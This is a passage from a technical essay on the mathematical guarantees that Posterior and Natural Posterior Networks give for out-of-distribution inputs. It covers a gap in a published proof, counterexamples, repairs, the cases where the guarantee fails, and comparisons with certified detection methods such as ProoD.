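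By this argument, the evidence along a ray falls faster than exponentially, roughly as exp(−δ²‖Vx‖²/2). For example, with six radial layers in six dimensions whose shifts add up to at most 6, a latent vector at distance 20 from the origin ends up at least 14 from it. The standard Gaussian density there is at most 0.004 × e⁻⁹⁸, or about 10⁻⁴⁵. For a class with 4,200 training examples, the evidence is then below 10⁻⁴⁰, even if the determinants raise it tenfold.

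The lemma does not cover the masked autoregressive flows that Charpentier and colleagues also tried. Those need the general argument based on bounded derivatives.

### A gap in the published proof

For a general density, Charpentier and colleagues look only at its values along the half-line that z follows. They use the one-dimensional fact that a function with a finite integral and a bounded derivative must tend to zero. Barbălat's lemma, known in control theory, is slightly more general because it requires only uniform continuity instead of a bounded derivative.

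To see why this holds for a non-negative function, suppose its slope never exceeds M in magnitude. Wherever the function reaches a height ε, it stays above ε/2 for a distance of ε/(2M) on each side. Each stretch contributes an area of at least ε²/(2M), so a finite total area allows only finitely many separate stretches. Without a bound on the slope, the function could keep spiking to a height of 1 forever and still have finite total area, if each spike were half as wide as the one before.

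Using this fact requires the density to have a finite integral along the half-line. Charpentier and colleagues infer that it does because the density is normalized. This inference is valid in a one-dimensional latent space but not in two or more dimensions, because normalization fixes only the integral over the whole space, where a line has zero volume. The counterexamples and the repair below are original reasoning, not published results.

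Consider a two-dimensional density shaped like a long ridge:

p(z₁, z₂) = ½ · max(0, 1/(1 + |z₁|) − |z₂|).

A slice across the ridge at z₁ is a triangle with area ½/(1 + |z₁|)². Adding up all the slices gives exactly 1, so the density is normalized, and its slope is at most ½ in each coordinate. Along the top of the ridge, however, the density is ½/(1 + z₁), and its integral from 0 to t is ½ log(1 + t), which grows without limit. The published argument therefore breaks down on this half-line. (The ridge has sharp edges, but smoothing them would not change this.)

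The theorem's conclusion still holds in this example, because the density along the ridge does tend to zero.

### Repairing the proof with balls instead of lines

The proof can be repaired by applying the area argument to the whole latent space instead of a single line. Let p be a normalized density in H dimensions whose gradient has length at most M, and suppose that p does not tend to zero far from the origin. Then, for some ε > 0, there are points arbitrarily far from the origin where the density is at least ε. We can choose an infinite sequence of these points that are all more than ε/M apart.

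In a ball of radius ε/(2M) around each point, the density falls by at most M × ε/(2M) = ε/2 from its value at the centre, so it is at least ε/2 throughout. Every ball therefore holds at least a fixed amount of probability, ε/2 times its volume. The balls do not overlap and there are infinitely many, so the total probability would be infinite. But the total must be 1, so the density must tend to zero.

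This shows that the density vanishes in every direction, including along the top of a ridge. It also weakens the condition on the encoder, which now only has to move the latent vector infinitely far away. This happens whenever Vx ≠ 0. If V is not the zero matrix, the inputs with Vx = 0 form a subspace of lower dimension and so have zero volume. Because there are finitely many regions, the exceptions from all of them combined also have zero volume.

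V therefore only needs to be non-zero in each region where rays end. Suppose its rows are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which are dependent because the second is twice the first. Every input then lands on a single line in the latent space, but its latent vector still moves infinitely far along that line unless x₁ = −2x₂. This weaker requirement matters because Charpentier and colleagues cite Hein and colleagues when they call independent rows realistic for trained networks, but Hein and colleagues only rule out identical rows. Rows can all be different without being independent, as with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

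The repaired proof shows that the evidence tends to zero, but not how far out an input has to be for the evidence to be small. A density with bounded slopes can have a second peak at any distance, as long as the total probability is 1. Bounding the evidence at a given distance also requires knowing how much probability lies further out.

*Variations on Barbălat's Lemma* (Farkas and Wegner, 2014) proves a bound of this kind in one dimension. If the slope of a non-negative function never exceeds c, its value at t is at most (1 + c) times the square root of its remaining integral beyond t. A similar calculation in H dimensions replaces the square root with the power 1/(H + 1), because a density of ε at a point requires a cone around it containing probability proportional to ε^(H+1). With 16 latent dimensions, the power is 1/17, so the probability in the surrounding region must fall by a factor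 of 10¹⁷ to lower the bound by a factor of 10. The general theorem is therefore much less informative than the calculation for radial flows.

### When the derivatives are unbounded

Charpentier and colleagues add that a slightly weaker conclusion holds without bounded derivatives. The evidence then tends to zero "in density", where density means a share of the half-line. Narrow spikes in p can continue forever, but for any ε > 0, the share of the stretch from 0 to T on which p is at least ε falls to zero as T grows.

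This follows easily if the density has a finite integral along the half-line. The total length on which p is at least ε cannot exceed that integral divided by ε, so it is a finite length in an ever longer stretch. But the weaker version has the same gap as the main proof, and here even the conclusion can fail on a particular ray. For z₁ ≥ 0, let

p(z₁, z₂) = max(0, 1 − |z₂| · e^(z₁)),

and let p be zero elsewhere. The slices now have area e^(−z₁), which again adds up to 1. This ridge gets narrower but no lower, so the density along its top stays at 1 forever.

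Such half-lines must be rare. Starting from the offset a, we can write the integral of p over the latent space in polar coordinates, as an integral over all directions u of

∫ p(a + r · u) · r^(H−1) dr.

The total is 1, so this inner integral is finite for almost every direction. The factor r^(H−1) is at least 1 when r is at least 1, so the integral of p without that factor is also finite from r = 1 outward. The one-dimensional argument then applies to almost every direction in the latent space.

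If the rows of V are independent, this result holds for almost every input, because Vx can point in any latent direction and the inputs that lead to the exceptional directions have zero volume. If the rows are dependent, all the latent vectors from a region lie in a lower-dimensional slice of the latent space, and every direction in that slice could be exceptional. For example, if both rows of a two-dimensional encoder are equal, its half-lines all run along one diagonal line, and a narrowing ridge on that line could keep the evidence constant for half of all inputs.

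The polar argument also fills the gap in the published proof under the original assumptions. If the rows are independent, the integral along the half-line is finite for almost every x, but not for every x. When derivatives are bounded, the ball argument is stronger because it doesn't require independent rows.

| Density | What V needs | What happens to the evidence for almost every x |
|---|---|---|
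| Gaussian mixture or radial flow | Non-zero | Tends to zero at a Gaussian rate |
| Any density with bounded derivatives | Non-zero | Tends to zero, at an unknown rate |
| Any density | Independent rows | Tends to zero except on a vanishing share of the ray |

### What the model predicts in the limit

As the evidence n tends to zero, the posterior of a Natural Posterior Network for classification approaches its prior. The concentration of class k is 1 + n · χₖ, and the decoder's softmax output χₖ cannot exceed 1. Every concentration therefore tends to 1, every class probability tends to 1/K, and vacuity tends to 1.

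The theorem of Hein and colleagues can apply to the decoder's output on the same ray, since the encoder and the linear decoder together form an ordinary ReLU classifier. With three classes, if the decoder gives class one a probability of 0.9997 and the evidence has fallen to 0.001, the final prediction for that class is (1 + 0.0009997)/3.001, or about 0.334.

In regression and count models, the decoder's output χ can grow along the ray. The posterior averages the prior and χ, weighted by their evidence, so it returns to the prior only if both the evidence n and the product n · χ tend to zero. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that the posterior returns to the prior for every exponential-family target, but their theorem proves only that n tends to zero. Suppose a regression model has a one-dimensional latent space with a Cauchy density, which has heavy tails and bounded derivatives. The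 evidence falls like 1/δ², but if the predicted mean grows in proportion to δ, its square grows like δ². The product of the evidence and the squared mean need not vanish, so the predicted variance need not return to its prior value.

Radial flows and Gaussian mixtures avoid this problem because their evidence falls at a Gaussian rate, fast enough to outweigh a decoder whose output grows exponentially or as a power of δ. With these densities, regression and count models also return to their priors.

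Charpentier and colleagues also give the form of the resulting predictions, which for regression is a Student distribution. At their prior settings it has one degree of freedom, a centre of 0 and a scale of about 14, while the training targets have a standard deviation of 1. Half of its probability lies more than about 14 units from the centre, so the prediction is extremely vague.

For counts, the predictive distribution is a narrow negative binomial. At the prior settings, it gives a count of zero a probability of 1/2 and a count of ten or more a probability of 1/1,024.

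An ensemble of Natural Posterior Networks also returns to the prior if every member's evidence vanishes along the ray.

### What carries over to the Posterior Network

The original Posterior Network paper contains no theorem of this kind. In it, Charpentier and colleagues argue only from the certainty budget, which does not determine where high evidence lies. For example, the narrowing ridge integrates to 1 but keeps its full height at any distance.

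The proof for the Natural Posterior Network carries over almost unchanged. Charpentier and colleagues used ReLU or leaky ReLU encoders, which are piecewise affine. The batch normalization after the encoder is a fixed rescaling once training ends, so a non-zero V stays non-zero.

The remaining difference is that the Posterior Network has a separate density for each class. By default these are radial flows, so each density tends to zero as z moves away. Because there are finitely many classes, the evidence for all of them tends to zero at the same time. Every concentration then tends to 1, and the prediction tends to the uniform distribution.

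*Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) states a version of the theorem for class-specific densities. Its model classifies the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The model computes evidence from each node's own features, as a Posterior Network does, then replaces it with a weighted average of the evidence for that node and the nodes connected to it. The theorem again assumes independent rows and densities with bounded derivatives. Its proof uses the Natural Posterior Network result as a lemma, so it has the same gap, and the same repairs apply.

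The guarantee for the final evidence covers only a node without neighbours. If a node has a weight of 0.3 in its own average and its neighbours each have evidence of 50, its total tends to 0.7 × 50 = 35 as its own features become more extreme. Stadler and colleagues intend this, so that reliable neighbours can compensate for a node's corrupted features. The evidence from the node's own features still tends to zero, so a detector can use that as its score instead of the total. Stadler and colleagues also note that their model has no guaranteed behaviour for OOD inputs close to the training data.

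## When does the guarantee not apply?

By the theorem, if a ReLU encoder is followed by a density with bounded derivatives, the evidence goes to zero along almost every ray δx as δ grows. Each part of this statement leaves out inputs or networks that matter in practice. The formulas below are constructed examples, not taken from trained models, and each isolates one condition.

### Ordinary images never reach the limit

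Pixel values have a maximum, so scaling soon takes an image outside the range of valid images. Suppose preprocessing maps pixel values from [0, 1] to [−2, 2] by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a typical training image then has length √3,072 ≈ 55, and no valid image is longer than about 111. A typical image therefore leaves the valid range by δ = 2, and a theorem about δ → ∞ does not restrict the evidence before that point.

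An encoder can even satisfy every condition of the theorem and ignore nearly all differences between valid inputs. With one input and one latent coordinate, let

f(x) = 0.001x + 0.999 · ReLU(x − 1) − 0.999 · ReLU(−x).

This function has a slope of 0.001 between x = 0 and x = 1, and a slope of 1 elsewhere. With a standard Gaussian density on z, the evidence goes to zero along every ray, as the theorem requires, but the density changes by less than one part in a million between x = 0 and x = 1. If all the training data lie between 0 and 0.1, an input at 1 gets practically the same evidence as they do.

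The out-of-domain test, which leaves pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, comes closer to the theorem's limit. Charpentier and colleagues say that their almost perfect scores on this test agree with the theorem. But such scores are a poor guide to performance on normally scaled images. In earlier tests of the Posterior Network, with a VGG16 encoder trained on CIFAR-10, they report an AUPR of 99.3 for unscaled pictures of house numbers and 77.7 for the same kind of pictures on the normal scale.

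The guarantee is more useful for tables of measurements, where a faulty sensor or a wrong unit can multiply a value by a thousand.

### No distance at which the evidence must be low

Let the encoder be z = f(x) = x₁ − x₂, with a standard Gaussian density on z and 1,000 training examples. The evidence is 399 at z = 0 and 0.0015 at z = 5. An input starting at the origin reaches z = 5 after moving 5 units along the x₁ axis, but if it moves along the line x₁ = x₂, z stays at 0 and the evidence stays at 399 at any distance.

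| Direction x | z at δx | δ at which \|z\| = 5 | Evidence at δ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2δ | 2.5 | 0, to any practical precision |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.1δ | 50 | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.01δ | 500 | 242 |
| (1, 0.999) | 0.001δ | 5,000 | 397 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | never | 399 |

The theorem holds for the first four directions, but along (1, 0.999) an input can grow a hundredfold and lose less than 1% of its evidence. In general, once a ray reaches its last affine region, where z = δVx + a, the latent vector is guaranteed to be at least R from the origin when δ ≥ (R + ‖a‖)/‖Vx‖. The theorem does not bound ‖Vx‖ away from zero, so no single δ works for every direction.

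A ray can also enter its last region very far from the origin. For example, ReLU(x − 1,000) is zero until x reaches 1,000 and rises only after that. The theorem does not limit how large this threshold can be, unlike the bound that Hein and colleagues proved for radial basis function networks.

### Directions in which the latent vector stands still

The encoder x₁ − x₂ always outputs zero along the direction (1, 1), so the evidence never falls. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only "almost any" x, because a line has no area in the plane.

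More inputs leave far more room for such directions. If an encoder maps 3,072 pixel values to 16 latent coordinates, the null space of each V, the set of inputs x with Vx = 0, has at least 3,072 − 16 = 3,056 dimensions. Charpentier and colleagues mistakenly claim that independent rows leave no null space, and conclude from this that no input pixel is "dead". Even without dead pixels, there can still be a null space. For example, x₁ − x₂ depends on both of its inputs but does not change along the direction (1, 1).

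A null space produces an exceptional ray only if the ray ends up in the region where that V applies. For example, four ReLU units can compute |x₁| + |x₂|. Where both inputs are positive, V = (1, 1), and its null direction (1, −1) points out of that region. The same happens in the other three regions, so the output grows along every ray. Exceptional rays are therefore possible with 3,056 null dimensions, but not inevitable.

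The theorem holds for almost every direction because the exceptional inputs have zero volume, but many unfamiliar inputs do not come from random directions. When one sensor fails, the input moves along a single coordinate axis, and when a camera's exposure changes, all pixels shift together. The theorem might not hold for a particular axis, so one has to check that the corresponding column of V is non-zero in the region where the ray ends.

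A non-negligible share of directions in the input space lie close to the null space. In the plane, about 1% of directions are within one degree of the line through the origin and (1, 1). Along these directions, an input must be more than 200 units long before x₁ − x₂ reaches 5.

In 3,072 dimensions, nearly every direction is close to the null space in this sense. A random direction has on average only 16/3,072, or 0.5%, of its squared length outside a null space of 3,056 dimensions. Suppose the encoder is linear and V has 16 perpendicular rows of length 1. A noise image with the typical length of 55 then lands about 4 units from the latent origin, which is also the typical distance for a standard Gaussian in 16 dimensions. If the latent density is that Gaussian, the noise gets as much evidence as an ordinary training image. Multiplying the noise by ten moves it to a distance of 40, where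 the density is lower by a factor of e⁷⁹². The theorem covers this enlarged noise but places no limit on the evidence for the original.

### Is an ignored direction irrelevant?

In defence, Charpentier and colleagues argue that a feature the encoder ignores is not informative for the task, and that it may be desirable for such a feature not to affect the uncertainty. Their example is a network that classifies shapes and does not represent colour in its latent space. It would probably miss a change of colour, and they consider this task-dependent definition of OOD reasonable.

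The defence works if the ignored direction stays irrelevant under new conditions. Suppose a network detects blockages in a pipe from the pressures x₁ and x₂ at its two ends. In the training data, all pressures are between 2 and 4 bar, and the difference x₁ − x₂ is enough to predict the label. The network then receives readings of about 400 bar at both ends, with an ordinary difference between them. Its evidence is high because it ignores the overall pressure. This is correct if the same difference indicates a blockage at any pressure. If the relation changes at high pressure, the prediction may be wrong, and the network has no training data to support its high evidence.

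The training data fit both possibilities, so we cannot use a training loss to determine which one is true. The defence therefore depends on information about the task that the head does not contain. It is convincing for shape and colour, because a person can say in advance that colour should not matter, but much weaker for a direction that the encoder discards only because the training data hardly varied along it.

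### Encoders that level off

The function

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

has the shape of a tent. It rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, returns to 0 at x = 1 and stays there, because the slopes 1, −2 and 1 cancel. With a standard Gaussian density on z and 1,000 training examples, the evidence is 242 at x = 0 and 399 for every x beyond 1 in size. The head is more confident about an input of one million than about an input at the centre.

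The theorem does not apply to this encoder because V is zero in both outer regions. It is unclear whether training could produce a similar encoder. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained classifier violating their own, weaker condition unless its output is constant, but they leave open how training could enforce it.

The tent is fragile, which supports their view. Changing the middle weight from −2 to −1.99 gives z = 0.01x for x above 1, so z reaches 5 at x = 500 and the evidence vanishes after all. A second layer, however, can build the same tent in a way that survives small changes:

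f(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)).

When |x| is greater than 1, the outer unit's input is negative and the unit switches off. If every weight changes by a few per cent, the unit still switches off far from zero. An encoder without skip connections becomes constant in this way whenever all the units in one hidden layer switch off along a ray. This happens easily in a layer with one unit, but much less easily in a layer with hundreds. If a skip connection carries the signal around the layer, switching off the layer does not by itself make the encoder constant.

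Charpentier and colleagues used leaky ReLU in all their encoders, which prevents units from switching off completely. With a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, the two-layer tent continues downwards and reaches z = −5 at about x = 500. More generally, if a fully connected leaky ReLU encoder has at least as many inputs as latent coordinates, and every layer has at least that many units, then every V is a product of weight matrices and invertible diagonal matrices, and its rows are linearly independent for almost every choice of weights. Leaky ReLU makes the theorem's condition easy to meet, although the evidence may fall a hundred times more slowly.

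### Features that cannot leave a bounded region

The theorem also doesn't apply if the encoder's last operation keeps z within fixed limits. Suppose f(x) = tanh(x), and one class has 100 training examples spread evenly between x = 3 and x = 4. Their latent values lie between 0.9951 and 0.9993, and a Gaussian fitted to them has a mean of 0.9979 and a standard deviation of 0.0012. An input of one million maps to z = 1. Its evidence is about 6,700, roughly three times that of the training example at x = 3.

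Many encoders instead divide the feature vector by its length. Far out on a ray, the features are δVx + a. As δ grows, their direction approaches that of Vx, so z approaches a fixed point on the unit sphere. The evidence approaches the density at that point, which may be high or low.

Vision–language models such as CLIP, which learn from pairs of images and captions, output unit-length vectors of this kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues, 2026) fits a density directly on the sphere and uses the negative log-density as the uncertainty score. Its flow starts from a uniform distribution and moves it smoothly over the sphere, so the density cannot reach zero anywhere. *GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a joint density of image and text vectors. No far-data limit can hold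 on a sphere, because distances there are bounded, so both methods depend on the encoder mapping unusual inputs to sparsely populated regions. Ju and colleagues treat this as an empirical assumption and describe a formal proof for such encoders as an open problem.

A detector can lose the far-data limit without getting worse on ordinary images. Rescaling feature vectors to unit length rules out the theorem, but it can also make the density fit better. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested this rescaling on 44 models, using detectors that measure how far a feature vector lies from the training data relative to the data's spread in each direction. Rescaling consistently improved OOD detection. They explain that the original feature lengths vary strongly, which violates the assumption that the features follow a Gaussian distribution.

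### Layer normalization and attention

Layer normalization, a standard part of transformers, has a similar effect to division by length. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Before the scale and shift, (1, 2, 3) and (1,000, 2,000, 3,000) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The output always lies on a fixed ellipsoid (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*).

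Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study how layer normalization affects predictions far from the training data in infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence. If the network has at least one layer normalization anywhere, its expected output stays below a bound that depends on the training data but not on the input. Without layer normalization, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. They also show that no such bound covers every set of weights that minimizes the training loss, so the result depends on which weights gradient descent finds.

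Their experiments with ordinary networks of two 128-unit layers agree with the theory. Outside the training range, the networks' predictions continued in a straight line without layer normalization and levelled off with it. When they trained on proteins with a small surface area and tested on proteins with a larger one, layer normalization raised R², the share of variance explained, from 0.31 to 0.50. Bounded outputs are an advantage when the output is the prediction, but when the output is the input to a density, the evidence need not vanish far from the training data.

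Whether this happens depends on where the normalization is applied. A transformer represents an image as a set of vectors called tokens. Each block computes updates and adds them to the tokens through a skip connection. In the common Pre-LN design, layer normalization is applied to the input of each update, not to the tokens themselves. For fixed weights, every update is then bounded. A token's final value is therefore its initial value plus a bounded amount, so it still grows when the input does. Kan and colleagues analyse how large the tokens can become as the number of blocks grows, which is a different question from how they respond to a larger input.

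Pre-LN transformers usually apply one more layer normalization after the last block. This confines the features to an ellipsoid, so a density head attached after it cannot keep the far-data limit. A head attached just before this normalization could keep the limit, provided the first token grows with the input and the head's own layers do not cancel that growth.

Newer designs that drop layer normalization have the same problem. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalization layer, including the final one, with Dynamic Tanh, which computes γ · tanh(αx) + β per coordinate. Large inputs push every coordinate towards γ + β or −γ + β, so the features end up near a corner of a box. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) describes a successor that also uses tanh but adjusts its input range to each token's statistics, and mentions another that replaces tanh with the error function,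 which is also bounded.

Attention without normalization behaves more like a ReLU network. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) contains a lemma about a single attention layer whose tokens are plain numbers. As one token x grows and the others stay fixed, the layer's output at x approaches a straight line, x · a + b. The slope a depends on the layer's weights and the number of other tokens, but not on those tokens' values.

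However, the slope can be zero. An attention head computes a weighted average of the tokens, in which a token's weight at x increases with its score when paired with x. In this simple setting, the score of x with itself is c · x², and its score with another token y is c · x · y, where c depends on the head's parameters. If c is negative, the head gives almost no weight to x when x is large, and its output approaches one of the other tokens. A layer made only of such heads therefore has a bounded output, unless a skip connection adds x back.

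### Why batch normalization is different

Batch normalization does not weaken a Posterior Network's guarantee, because a latent vector that goes to infinity still does so after a fixed rescaling.

| Last step before the density | Where z goes along a ray | Limit of the evidence, for a radial flow or Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | To infinity, unless Vx = 0 | Zero |
| Batch normalization with fixed statistics | To infinity, unless Vx = 0 | Zero |
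| Tanh or Dynamic Tanh | To a point in a box | The evidence at that point |
| Division by length | To a point on a sphere | The evidence at that point |
| Layer normalization | To a point on an ellipsoid | The evidence at that point |

The table covers networks whose layers before the last step are piecewise affine. The last two rows also require that the features do not shrink to zero or to a vector with equal coordinates.

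The normalization layer's statistics must be fixed. A layer left in training mode computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of test inputs. Suppose every image in the batch has pixels on the wrong scale, and the latent vectors have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 50. The layer rescales them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where they can get the same evidence as normal images.

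### Steep densities and rounding

Unlike a radial flow or a Gaussian mixture, a masked autoregressive flow can form a narrowing ridge of density that never gets lower, if its layers' scaling factors are unbounded. For example, this can happen with three layers in three dimensions, where the first multiplies z₃ by e^|z₁|, the second multiplies z₂ by e^|z₃| using the enlarged z₃, and the third divides z₃ by e^|z₁| to undo the first.

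The flow maps a point (t, 0, 1) with positive t to itself. The second layer stretches the volume around the point by a factor of e^(e^t), and the other two layers' effects on volume cancel. The density at the point is therefore the standard Gaussian density times e^(e^t). This density is about 8 at t = 2 and about 230,000 at t = 3, and it grows without limit as t increases, even though the flow is invertible and its density integrates to 1.

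A flow's density must tend to zero far from the origin if the flow is continuous and invertible on the whole latent space, has a continuous inverse, and has a determinant, which measures how much it stretches space, that never exceeds some constant M. Such a flow maps only a bounded set of points to within any given distance of the origin, so it maps distant points to distant points, where the Gaussian density tends to zero. The flow's density is at most M times that Gaussian density, so it tends to zero too. The designer can guarantee the bound on the determinant by limiting the scale in every layer, without checking any derivatives.

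Rounding causes the opposite problem, because it can also erase the evidence for familiar inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, a standard Gaussian density in 16 dimensions rounds to exactly zero beyond a distance of about 13 from the centre. Inputs at distances of 14 and 1,000 then have the same computed density, but they can still be separated from the training data.

Rounding loses much more information when the prior is added. For ten classes, the total concentration α₀ is 10 plus the evidence, and adding less than about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to a 32-bit floating-point number near 10 leaves it unchanged. With a standard Gaussian latent density in 16 dimensions and a budget of 5,000, the evidence is 0.002 at the centre and drops below that threshold at a distance of about 4.1. About 40% of samples from this Gaussian lie farther out. A detector that ranks inputs by α₀ would give these in-distribution inputs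 the same score as inputs arbitrarily far away.

Training normally raises the evidence far above this level. Ranking inputs by log-density avoids the problem because a computer can store −100 and −500,000 as easily as −1.

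## Do other methods give stronger guarantees?

Some methods give stronger guarantees for particular inputs, but they train on OOD examples, which the posterior networks avoid. The Natural Posterior Network's theorem covers the limit as an input moves infinitely far along a ray, and gives no distance at which the evidence must be low. A density fitted to the inputs themselves can give such a distance, and interval arithmetic can bound a network's confidence for every small change to a given image.

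### Gaussian mixtures on the input

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combined an ordinary classifier with two Gaussian mixtures over the pixels. The mixture p(x | in) models the training data, and p(x | out) models a large collection of other images. If both kinds of input are equally common, the predicted probability of class k is

(p(x | in) · p(k | x, in) + p(x | out)/K) / (p(x | in) + p(x | out)),

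where K is the number of classes and p(k | x, in) is the classifier's softmax output. The Natural Posterior Network's prediction has the same form, with its evidence n in place of p(x | in) and the constant K in place of p(x | out).

Because the densities are Gaussian mixtures, Meinke and Hein can bound the prediction over a whole ball of radius R around a point x₀. Inside the ball, a component centred at μ is highest at the point nearest to μ and lowest at the point farthest from it. Its distance from μ is therefore at least d(x₀, μ) − R, or zero if the ball contains μ, and at most d(x₀, μ) + R. Using the shorter distance for every component of p(x | in) and the longer one for every component of p(x | out) gives an upper bound b on the ratio of the two densities. No class probability in the ball can then exceed

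(1/K) · (1 + K · b)/(1 + b).

In an example with ten classes and one-dimensional inputs, each mixture is a single Gaussian centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for the training data and 2 for the OOD data. For the ball of radius 1 around x₀ = 6, b is 0.0034 and no class probability exceeds 0.103. For a radius of 3, the bound rises to 0.998, which is useless, although the probability cannot exceed 0.158. The bound is loose because it evaluates the training density at a distance of 3 from the centre of the Gaussians and the OOD density at a distance of 9.

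A limit along rays describes what eventually happens in one direction at a time, and it may not hold in some exceptional directions. The ball bound covers every direction at a finite distance, and anyone with the fitted centres and widths can calculate it before using the model.

Meinke and Hein also give a distance from the nearest training example beyond which every class probability is at most (1 + ε)/K. This requires every OOD component to be wider than every training component, so that p(x | out) dominates far away. The distance given by the published formula is too short, because the last step of the proof drops a factor of √2. In the example above, with a training example at 0 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a distance of 2.63, where a class can still have a probability of 0.217. The probability falls to the stated bound of 0.11 only at 3.72. The error does not affect the ball bound,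 which does not use that step.

To test the ball bound, they took 200 images of uniform noise for each of five datasets and calculated the largest ball around each image in which no class probability could exceed 1.1/K. They then searched these balls for inputs that would fool other detectors. For the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues, they found an input in every ball, on every dataset, that got higher confidence than the median test image. The network with the bound had a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network. However, it also gave nearly uniform predictions for about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images.

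These balls surround noise, which is easy to distinguish from photographs. Meinke and Hein's mixtures are too crude to give useful bounds around natural images that resemble the training data.

### Interval bounds around OOD images

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, wanted a bound that holds when every pixel of an OOD image can change by a small amount ε. The Gaussian-mixture bound is too loose to help much here. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by 0.01, the image can move a Euclidean distance of up to 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55, and Meinke and Hein's distance measure stretches some directions much further. Even around noise images, the bounds were higher than the confidence on any test image.

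Bitterwolf and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest values each unit can take. Consider a unit that computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1) for inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, each of which can change by up to 0.01 in either direction. The lowest output combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, which gives 0.98 − 0.93 + 0.1 = 0.15. The highest is 1.02 − 0.87 + 0.1 = 0.25. The next layer starts from these intervals, and the last layer gives an upper bound on the confidence.

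The intervals are always valid but can be much too wide. If the next layer subtracts this unit from an identical copy, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.1 to 0.1. This excess width accumulates with depth. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore used fairly shallow networks and trained them to keep the confidence bound low on a set of 50 million OOD images.

They measured this with a guaranteed AUROC, which replaces the confidence of each OOD image with its upper bound. For pixel changes of up to 0.03, a house-number classifier with 96.3% accuracy had a guaranteed AUROC of at least 97.3 on four OOD test sets. CIFAR-10 was harder, and even for changes of up to 0.01, their preferred model had an ordinary AUROC of 85.6 against CIFAR-100 but a guaranteed one of only 42.3. A network trained with outlier exposure, which is trained for uniform predictions on OOD images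 but has no bound on its confidence, had an ordinary AUROC of 92.4, but an attack reduced it to 11.0.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed most of the cost in accuracy by separating the bound from the classifier. Their method, ProoD, trains a small second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability s(x) that an input is in-distribution. The prediction is

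s(x) · p(k | x, in) + (1 − s(x))/K.

Since p(k | x, in) cannot exceed 1, the predicted probability of any class is at most 1/K + s(x) · (K − 1)/K. If interval bounds show that s stays below 0.2 around an image, then with ten classes no class can have a probability above 0.28 there, however confident the classifier is. Only the discriminator needs to be shallow, so the classifier can have any architecture.

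On CIFAR-10, ProoD's accuracy was 95.0%, the same as an ordinary network's, while a retrained version of the earlier method reached only 87.4%. With house numbers as OOD inputs, ProoD had an ordinary AUROC of 98.3 but a guaranteed one of only 53.3, slightly above the 50 expected from random guessing. Meinke and colleagues also found that no method, including theirs, could give a useful bound on the false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

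ProoD also has a far-data limit, without using a density. The discriminator's last hidden layer uses ReLU, so its units are never negative, and all the weights after it are negative. If any of these units keeps growing along a ray, s(x) goes to zero and the prediction goes to 1/K. The last hidden layer must therefore not stay constant along the ray, which is almost the same condition as for a density head. Meinke and colleagues report that this condition held in every case they checked.

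Interval bounds apply only to small changes around a particular input. You can calculate the bound for any new image, but no theorem ensures that it will be low for a new kind of image. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that detectors with proofs could not compete with adversarially trained ones at a common setting of 8/255, about 0.031 per pixel. However, *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, warns that using OOD data in adversarial training may reduce performance on in-distribution inputs. In Meinke and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, one such method reached an accuracy of 68.3%, against 77.4% for an ordinary network.

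### What a distance-preserving encoder would add

A Posterior Network fits its density behind an encoder, so a bound on the density does not directly give a bound for the inputs. It would do so if the encoder f preserved distances to within fixed factors:

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖, with L₁ > 0.

This two-sided Lipschitz condition is central to *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020). The lower bound stops the encoder from placing very different inputs close together, and the upper bound stops small input changes from causing large changes in its output.

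For a density head, the lower bound would give an explicit distance beyond which evidence is negligible, rather than only a limit along rays. Suppose L₁ = 0.5 and the density is a mixture of standard Gaussians in six dimensions, centred on the latent vectors of 5,000 training examples. An input at least 20 units from every training example, in any direction, then lands at least 10 units from every centre, and its evidence is below 10⁻²⁰. The upper bound would allow Meinke and Hein's ball argument to be applied, because a ball of radius R around an input maps into a latent ball of radius L₂ · R. Both results also need a density that is low away from the training vectors. They would fail if a flow put surplus evidence in an empty part of the latent space, even if the encoder satisfied both bounds.

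A piecewise affine encoder that reduces the number of dimensions cannot satisfy the lower bound with L₁ > 0 on the whole input space, because two inputs in the same region that differ only along a null-space direction get the same z.

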